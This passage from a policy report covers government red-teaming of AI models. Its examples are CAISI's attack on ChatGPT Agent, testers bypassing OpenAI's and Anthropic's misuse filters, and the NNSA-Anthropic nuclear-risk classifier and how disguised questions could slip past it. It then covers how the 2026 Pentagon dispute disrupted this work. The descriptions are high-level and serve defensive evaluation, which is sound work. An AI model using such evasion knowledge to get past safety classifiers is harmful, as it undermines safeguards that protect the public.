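None of the published scores relied on secret information. The American tests used public benchmarks, and the British ones mixed public tasks with tasks the institute had written. Anthropic or OpenAI could have run the American tests without help. The main benefit was that an outside party ran them, so the case for government testing depended on what came later.

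### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure made the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

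Testing changed less than Lutnick's promise to lift standards suggests, because those standards had never bound anyone where testing was concerned. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept CAISI within NIST, where it would still make voluntary agreements, lead unclassified evaluations and work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

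His instructions narrowed CAISI's focus to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NSM-25 had also listed models acting on their own and risks to civil rights and privacy. CAISI gained the tasks of assessing foreign models, including for hidden malicious behaviour, and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. The Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2026, but its mandate still includes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

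MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST did not say when this happened or which terms changed, so Anthropic's new terms could date from before or after the break of February 2026. If they came after it, the Commerce Department was still making agreements with a company that the Pentagon had called a threat.

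### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

In September 2025 both companies described what the testing had achieved, and their accounts are much stronger evidence of its value than the 2024 scores.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It tested the released version in July and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that in some circumstances the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent could reach and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

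The British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its product settings, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. Towards the end, a tester needed advanced techniques to get past the whole system, and doing so set off many alarms that would probably have led to a ban in ordinary use.

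Anthropic gave both governments early versions of the filters it was building to stop people from bypassing Claude's safeguards, and let them test Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic patched some of them, but one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases. Anthropic also gave the testers internal documents and access to the filters' scores, which showed how close an attack had come to succeeding.

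These are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but adds no details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the institute's access to non-public tools and information. That access made the search faster, but it also led the testers to some failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach.

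The attack on ChatGPT Agent used methods from computer security and machine learning, and in principle a developer could hire people with those skills. Anthropic already paid members of the public to report flaws, and said specialist teams were better at finding subtle ones. But OpenAI described the two institutes' expertise in both AI and national security as critical to the work, and a developer would find it hard to hire a team with both.

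OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can achieve more than a single test before release, and Anthropic said that testers find more complex weaknesses once they know a system well. If so, a six-month halt also sets back later testing, because the developer's models and safeguards change in the meantime and testers have to learn them again.

### How far the agreements depended on the Pentagon

Neither agreement required the developer to sell anything to the Pentagon or anyone else. Anthropic signed its agreement at least six months before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and the civilian institute it signed with bought nothing from the company.

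The testing did draw on Pentagon staff, however. For the o1 test, specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, read records of the models' hacking attempts. They advised on how realistic the challenges were and what the results implied for real attacks. The NSA also led the classified cyber testing under NSM-25, and the Pentagon's AI office had a seat on the TRAINS Taskforce.

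A dispute with the Pentagon could make testing worse even if a developer's agreement with the Commerce Department stayed intact. If the Pentagon had withdrawn its staff from the o1 test, the score of 45% would have been the same, because software produced it. But the institute would have had to interpret that score with its own experts and those from Homeland Security, without the NSA's, and it would have had no classified cyber test to compare it with.

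The agreements were voluntary on both sides. A developer in a dispute with one department might become less willing to give another department a model without safeguards, particularly when the findings went to the White House. The President could also tell the Commerce Department to stop testing.

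## Nuclear testing with the NNSA, 2024 to 2025

Unlike the Commerce Department's published tests, the nuclear testing of Claude depended on secret information. This work is the fullest public example of the US government and an AI developer working together on a classified problem. The NNSA spent a year testing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency and Anthropic then developed a program to detect users who might be trying to build one.

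### Red-teaming Claude in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic and the NNSA formed their partnership in February 2024 and started testing that April, six months before NSM-25 made the agency the government's lead tester for nuclear risks. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a Top Secret environment. The pilot programme was due to end in February 2025, and Axios said it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This partnership continued under the new president, and Anthropic still described it as current in May 2025.

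Neither side has said much about the system the testers used. A Top Secret system is not automatically approved for Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons secrets. The Department of Energy's *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026) announced the NNSA's first cloud with organisation-wide approval for Secret-level Restricted Data only in June 2026. The testers of 2024 must therefore have used a system with a narrower approval or kept weapons data out of their prompts. Even if they kept it out of their prompts, a correct reply from Claude might have been Restricted Data.

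Anthropic has never published the results and did not receive all of them. It wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4 that the NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic could therefore learn roughly how a model had performed, but not which answers had worried the testers.

Anthropic also ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations internally, and the NNSA's judgement was the only evaluation it reported in this area. In biology, Anthropic had a long series of its own tests, so it would still have had some evidence if an outside tester had withdrawn.

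### How the two sides built the classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier, a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. Staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories also took part. Anthropic described the method in August 2025 and said that the limits on what each side could share were a greater difficulty than the technical work. The NNSA had to keep its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

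The red-teaming came first because the NNSA's experts learned from it what a worrying conversation with Claude looks like. Anthropic could not have done this alone, since its staff had no classified answers to check Claude's replies against.

The experts then wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that someone may be interested in developing a weapon rather than in nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team. A retired weapons scientist might have been able to write a similar list, but Anthropic needed the government for this step too, because only officials with authority over the secrets can decide how much detail is safe to release.

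Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could run on conversations in real time. The company needed the least help with this step. The NNSA could hardly have done it, since it had neither Claude's traffic nor the systems the classifier had to fit into.

To test the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels were already known. It took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and gives privacy as the reason for not using real conversations. The synthetic prompts let the NNSA examine the classifier's work without seeing any user data. Without the agency's examples, the prompts would have reflected only Anthropic staff's idea of what a weapons developer asks.

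Finally, Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the process. Anthropic probably did not need an expert for the easy prompts, such as a student's question about how a reactor works. But a weapons designer might find a question about a metal's properties revealing even if it looked routine to an engineer. The NNSA was the only authority Anthropic could ask about prompts like that.

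### What the test results imply

In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and never flagged a benign one. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, and all the errors were concerning prompts that it labelled benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally reported the reverse, that the classifier had mislabelled harmless conversations as harmful, and Axios later corrected it.

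Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were concerning, but the three rates imply the share. The classifier mislabeled 3.8% of all the prompts, and every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so they made up about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 81 were benign.

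Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would still flag none of 81 about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test is therefore consistent with a false positive rate of up to roughly 4%.

That limit may be too generous. It assumes each prompt was an independent trial, but prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble one another. Anthropic also improved the classifier between rounds and did not say whether it held back some prompts for a final test. If it reused prompts that had guided the improvements, the scores would overstate the classifier's performance on new ones.

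A small false positive rate matters here because nearly everyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 such conversations are concerning. This figure is an assumption because Anthropic hasn't published one, though it did say that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. At the detection rate in the test, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The usefulness of its warnings would depend on how many of the other 99,900 conversations it flagged by mistake.

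| Assumed false positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 4% | 95 | 3,996 | 2% |

At a false-positive rate of 4%, a reviewer would have to read about 43 flagged conversations to find each one that mattered. Showing that the rate was below 0.1%, to the same statistical standard, would have taken about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors. With a classifier already built, generating that many prompts would have been easy, but having NNSA experts check them would have taken considerable work.

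The overall accuracy of 96.2% is a poor guide to real use because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every prompt it was meant to catch.

### What Anthropic found in real use

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It reported that the classifier performed well but published no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the false positive rate on that traffic. The classifier did produce some false positives when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that were only about those events.

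Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second check called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events. Such a check makes false alarms much less of a problem, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% or more might be tolerable. But it reviews only flagged conversations, so it cannot catch concerning ones that the classifier missed.

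The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were trying deliberately alarming prompts on Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a useful blind test but an easy one, because people who don't know about a detector have no reason to hide from it. A serious weapons programme would disguise its questions and keep using any wording that escaped detection. The 5.2% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that someone who asks many questions is almost certain to be caught.

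The classifier also could not catch anything in traffic that Anthropic was not monitoring. If the company had monitored half of all conversations, for instance, a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would have caught about 47% of the concerning ones.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, raises a more basic objection. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she regards the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". In her view, a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

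A capable model might do more with public material than this argument implies. The student John Aristotle Phillips used only public material for his weapon design. The classifier can also flag people who want a weapon, which is useful even if Claude's answers would not have helped them. Khlaaf's doubts about the size of the danger are harder to dismiss. Because the red-teaming results are secret, nobody outside the partnership can tell whether Claude was giving real help when the NNSA tested it, or how much harm the classifier is likely to prevent.

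### What would last if the partnership ended

If the NNSA stopped working with Anthropic, the company could keep using the classifier, which needs nothing from the government to run. It could very probably keep the list of indicators too. Anthropic's teams built the list into a program for ordinary commercial traffic and offered to share the approach with competitors, so the indicators are unlikely to be classified. If they are unclassified, losing a facility clearance would not require the company to return them.

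Many of the indicators should stay useful for years, because the physics of nuclear weapons doesn't change and the materials they require change little. The classifier built on them would need more upkeep, because users bring up new subjects and people trying to evade detection learn what to avoid. Anthropic can handle some of this itself, as it did with the Middle East conversations, where it could see the mistake without secret knowledge. It is much less able to judge whether an unfamiliar technical question is cause for concern. If it got that wrong, it might never find out, since nothing would alert it to a missed conversation.

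The list of indicators becomes less complete as models become more capable. The NNSA based it on experience with Claude models available by about the spring of 2025. A later model might help with a step in weapons development where those models were useless, and the experts would have had little reason to write indicators for that step. They would have to test the new model to discover the gap.

The red-teaming results would go out of date soonest. A reassuring result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very weak evidence about a model released two years later, so each major model needs a new test. Anthropic had no internal nuclear evaluations, so if it stopped working with the NNSA, it would have to build some from public information, which would give a partial answer at best, or release its next model without a current nuclear test.

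The NNSA would also lose its early access to new models. It would lose a way to use its findings too, because the agency can write indicators but only a developer can apply them to its users' conversations.

### The NNSA and other developers

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the method and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but a developer that did so without the NNSA would have nobody to check its labels. Anthropic itself described the project as a blueprint for work "in partnership with NNSA".

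The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on AI and nuclear risks. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on the subject can themselves be hazardous, and the group releases material only after expert review. If another developer has adopted the classifier, the public may therefore not have heard about it.

A developer can do some nuclear testing without the secret information. In February 2025, OpenAI assessed deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, using two sets of nuclear questions. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, chosen mainly for their relevance to the spread of nuclear weapons. The other covered expert and practical knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive. OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

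OpenAI qualified that conclusion because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data and so could not properly assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It said that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". This supports Anthropic's claim that a company cannot judge nuclear risk alone, and it comes from a competitor with no stake in Anthropic's partnership. However, OpenAI added that nuclear material and the equipment to process it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to conceal, so knowledge is only part of what a bomb-maker needs.

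Two months later, OpenAI still treated nuclear risk as less pressing than some others. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear risk as a research category, for dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests for its research categories.

OpenAI had close ties with the NNSA's laboratories, and their work together that came closest to misuse testing was in biology. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an evaluation of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, in a working laboratory. Experts would carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure made up of standard tasks, used as a proxy for dangerous work, and the team would measure how much the model improved their accuracy and the number of tasks they completed. By January 2025, OpenAI expected the collaboration to lead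 to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*.

After that, the publicly known nuclear work mostly involved using the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promised support for the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear material. OpenAI said it would review the uses selectively and that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It therefore had cleared staff who could, in principle, have discussed a classified test.

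OpenAI's reasoning models later went onto Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists at all three NNSA laboratories share. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes the NNSA using AI for tasks such as analysing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments. In December 2025, OpenAI and the department signed a memorandum to explore more joint work. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) again describes evaluations in biology but none of nuclear misuse.

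The NNSA was looking for more partners of this kind. It asked AI developers and cloud providers for ideas under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission*, the agency wanted to develop and run models in classified settings, partly to develop nuclear weapons faster. The request's main topics did not include testing models for misuse. Microsoft likewise describes its contribution to the programme as secure computing and tools for scientists.

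No other developer has publicly disclosed red-teaming and a classifier closely comparable to Anthropic's. This is only moderate evidence that none exist, because the NNSA had been testing Claude for about seven months before Anthropic disclosed it, and another company might have chosen not to disclose similar work.

Anthropic also sold to the organisation testing its models. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore, one of the NNSA's laboratories, opened Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000, including people working on nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. The purchase created a procurement tie in addition to the testing tie from red-teaming. In February 2026, the President told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) afterwards quoted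 an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the review included the testing.

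## What the break of February and March 2026 stopped

The President's order that every agency stop using Claude, which led to the Energy Department's review, came out of a Pentagon contract negotiation unrelated to nuclear testing. The order still affected that testing because agencies can't test a model without using it.

### The dispute over military use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's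 AI contracts, which left little room for an exception.

The Pentagon based its case on command, saying that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Salem cites a Washington Post report that the two sides had argued over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile aimed at the United States. A commander with minutes to respond cannot wait to reach a software company. The Pentagon also had no other model in its classified cloud until shortly before the break (Tiron, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

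Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the limits covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits "reasonable" and thought large language models "not ready for prime time" in national security.

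The Pentagon maintained that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. If so, writing the two limits into the contract would have barely restricted it at first. The limits would have mattered later, if the law changed or its meaning was in doubt and somebody had to decide whether a use was allowed. The Pentagon thought the government alone should make that decision, while Anthropic wanted a promise that would hold whatever the government decided.

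On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

### What each order covered

President Trump posted his order on social media on the afternoon of 27 February. He told every federal agency to cease "all use of Anthropic's technology" immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He did not define "use" or make an exception for testing. More than a month later, the government had still issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Each agency had to interpret the order itself.

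About an hour after the President's post, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon, a military contractor whose cloud Anthropic had used to prepare Claude for government. Government lawyers later gave up most of the ban, telling the court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop them from writing software for a Pentagon system with Claude under an ordinary licence.

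The formal designations followed in two letters that Anthropic received on 4 March. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for its own national security systems. The other relied on section 4713 of Title 41, part of a law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Both statutes concern what the government buys, so neither designation clearly applied to CAISI's agreement to test models without paying for them. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In interim rulings, a judge in California blocked the first on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the second.

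The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then issued a memo ordering the military to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the memo to 6 March, a day later than the court does. Contractors had to stop using the products on Pentagon work by the same deadline. Systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence came first, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

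Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A test of Claude easily meets the last condition, since no other model can replace the one being tested. A search for dangers in a model is much harder to justify as direct support for an operation. If the NSA was running classified cyber tests of Claude on Pentagon systems, it would have needed Davies's permission to continue past the deadline.

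### How the orders reached the testers

In early March, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models. It also sent the company stop-work orders, which halt work under a contract without ending the contract.

The wording of the pause very probably covered red-teaming. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security partnerships at Anthropic, told WIRED in October 2025 that the NNSA was testing successive Claude models in its own secure cloud. A tester there typed questions into Claude and judged the replies, which would ordinarily count as using the model. It is less clear whether the pause covered other parts of the partnership. An expert can add to the list of nuclear warning signs, or check the classifier's labels for a set of prompts, without running Claude. That work could have continued under the pause, but if it was part of a contract, a stop-work order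 would have halted Anthropic's share of it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not say in its account which contracts the orders covered. The purchase of Claude for Lawrence Livermore's staff is an obvious candidate. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has disclosed whether the red-teaming had its own contract.

If the NNSA feared that Claude was unreliable, it had good reason to stop weapons scientists from using Claude, but also good reason to test what Claude would tell a stranger who wanted a bomb. The public could still use Claude after February, so the pause did nothing to reduce the risk that Claude would help such a person. For as long as the pause covered red-teaming, it also stopped the government from measuring that risk.

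Various offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, but the court did not report that CAISI stopped testing. Commerce could take Claude off its employees' computers and still accept a new model from Anthropic to test. The court later found too little evidence that Commerce's steps were a final decision even about using Anthropic's products. The removals are therefore poor evidence that the testing stopped, although they may have made CAISI's staff unsure whether they could run a Claude model.

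The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep all its users off Anthropic's tools. Its staff include the cyber specialists who helped the US AI Safety Institute interpret o1's hacking attempts in 2024. They could still have read records of someone else's test of Claude, but would have had trouble trying an attack themselves. The Department of Health and Human Services, whose National Institutes of Health belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, announced that it would disable its business version of Claude.

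On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can grant access to Restricted Data, refused a request to authorize a Claude model. The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies also cut off Claude within days. Nothing in the court's account suggests these agencies were testing it for dangerous abilities.

### Whether the nuclear work resumed

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin barred the agencies from carrying out the President's order and from maintaining any instruction that put it into effect. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) took effect on 2 April. It bound 17 agencies, including the Energy and Commerce Departments, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*. From that date, the NNSA could therefore no longer rely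 on the President's order to keep its pause in place.

The injunction did not require the NNSA to resume anything. Lin left each agency free to take any lawful step it could have taken before 27 February. The NNSA could have decided, for its own reasons, to stop working with Anthropic.

No public record shows whether the NNSA resumed nuclear testing of Claude. The General Services Administration announced on 3 April that it was making Anthropic's models available again, but there is less evidence about other agencies. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) summarises a report the government filed with the court that month. In it, civilian agencies said they had notified their staff and sent them copies of the injunction, which is a much smaller step than reopening a classified test.

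The government had argued that Anthropic was suffering little harm because agencies had not terminated its federal contracts. In her August ruling, Lin replied that this was because her injunction had restored the earlier state of affairs. Her reply suggests that the NNSA had withdrawn its stop-work orders, or at least had not canceled the contracts. It is weak evidence about red-teaming, because a contract can stay open while the experts work on something else.

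If the NNSA resumed as soon as the injunction took effect, the interruption to the two-year-old partnership lasted about a month. The loss would have been small unless Anthropic was about to release a model. If the NNSA never resumed, Anthropic lost the only nuclear evaluation it had reported.

### Which ties broke

The table shows how uneven the break was. "Stopped" includes temporary halts.

| Tie | Stopped | Continued | Unknown |
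|---|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | No reported halt | Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model by early April, according to the U.S. District Court | Whether officials went on briefing Anthropic about threats |
| Nuclear testing | The NNSA paused funded work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court | No confirmed testing; the classifier that Anthropic already ran on Claude's traffic did not need the NNSA to operate | Whether red-teaming resumed after 2 April |
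| CAISI testing | Commerce offices removed Claude from their systems, according to the U.S. District Court, but no test is known to have stopped | MeriTalk reported in May that CAISI had a renegotiated agreement with Anthropic | Whether CAISI paused any tests in March |
| Classified deployment | The Pentagon ordered removal within 180 days, according to CBS News | The military was still using Claude in the war on Iran in March, according to CBS News | Whether any exemptions outlasted the deadline |
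| Cleared staff | No reported withdrawal | Anthropic stated in its complaint of 9 March that its employees' clearances remained in place | Their status, and the company's, after that date |

The Pentagon cut the procurement tie deliberately and in public. The President's order was so broad that it also damaged the nuclear testing tie. There is no firm evidence that the other ties were halted, but secrecy makes this less reassuring, since a cancelled threat briefing would leave no public trace. The Pentagon's row also combines use and testing. Its staff used to evaluate each new Claude model before putting it into service, and they had no reason to do so once they were removing Claude.

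### Whether other companies became less willing to cooperate

In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's treatment of Anthropic would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understood how the technology could go wrong. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

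Most of this concerns speech and sales. Whether to let the government examine a model is a different decision, and fear could push a developer either way. It might hold back to avoid giving officials material they could use against it, or cooperate more to stay in favour.

Developers moved closer to the government after the break, at least in public, and there was no general retreat from cooperation. OpenAI announced a contract for the Pentagon's classified network within hours. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had already signed one. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, described the terms both had accepted as the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". CAISI announced further testing agreements in May. Even Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos in April and committed substantial resources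 to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. Wiley reports that the appeals court in Washington noted that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was chilling its own speech.

Developers' choices about what to disclose are harder to observe. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behaved, including how they failed. Governments need this kind of knowledge from developers. A competitor that found a similar weakness in its own model might have concluded that it should keep quiet about it.

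The court's findings narrow this concern somewhat. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while their private negotiations had stayed respectful. If so, a developer could still report a weakness to officials in confidence, but might be punished for publishing it. The government would then lose little information, but outside researchers and customers would lose more. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against even this milder effect, because it said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and kept its contract.

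### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. OpenAI says it still has three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's contract ties these limits much more closely to the law than Anthropic's were. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare applied whether or not the law required human control. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to those laws and policies could not loosen the limits. But the published clause does not forbid a use where existing policy already allows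 a weapon to act without human control.

OpenAI relies on technical control to close this gap. The Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and can update them. Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov once the model was running.

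The contract also provides for cleared OpenAI engineers to work alongside government users, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". This could erode the advantage Anthropic had from its own cleared developers. If an OpenAI safety researcher can watch a model fail on a classified task and has the clearance to understand why, OpenAI may learn things about its models that Anthropic never learned from Claude Gov. How much it learns depends on what the Pentagon lets those researchers see, which OpenAI does not specify.

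OpenAI also agreed to join a Pentagon working group where AI developers, cloud providers and officials would discuss new AI capabilities and national security challenges. OpenAI expected the government to invite leaders from the main AI companies. The Pentagon had just called Anthropic a security threat, so Anthropic was unlikely to be welcome and may have missed another source of information about the government's concerns.

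The contract replaced a supplier but not the nuclear testing. OpenAI does not provide models with their guardrails off under the agreement, so testers cannot use it to examine a model with reduced safeguards. The contract also excludes the NSA, so it does not replace the classified cyber testing either. The NNSA's experts could apply their general experience to OpenAI's models, but they would have to test them from the beginning.

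### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon found it much easier to sign a new supplier than to remove the old one. Hegseth's six-month period for removing Anthropic would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first memo set a deadline of 2 September. On 2 April, the day the injunction took effect, she issued an almost identical memo that no longer called Anthropic a supply chain risk and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The injunction let the Pentagon change suppliers, so it could continue removing Anthropic if it had lawful grounds.

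The order was slow to reach contractors. The Air Force issued its own version only on 21 May, and on 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that a program it used depended on Claude. Government lawyers had conceded that the section 3252 designation did not cover a contractor's general use of Claude as a tool, but the laboratory's demand did. A contractor that compared AI models for the Air Force could therefore have had to leave out Claude unless Davies granted an exemption.

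Other parts of the Pentagon were still using Anthropic's newest models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the NSA had access to Mythos 5 and that parts of the agency lost it in June amid the dispute.

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the system the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. That argument for the migration does not depend on Anthropic being dangerous, and it is stronger than the claim of sabotage. But it supports adding suppliers and does not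 explain why the Pentagon had to exclude one.

Michael also said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He offered no measurements, and he had a strong interest in presenting the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified platform, such as the ability to build agents, so this comparison is also a poor guide to the models.

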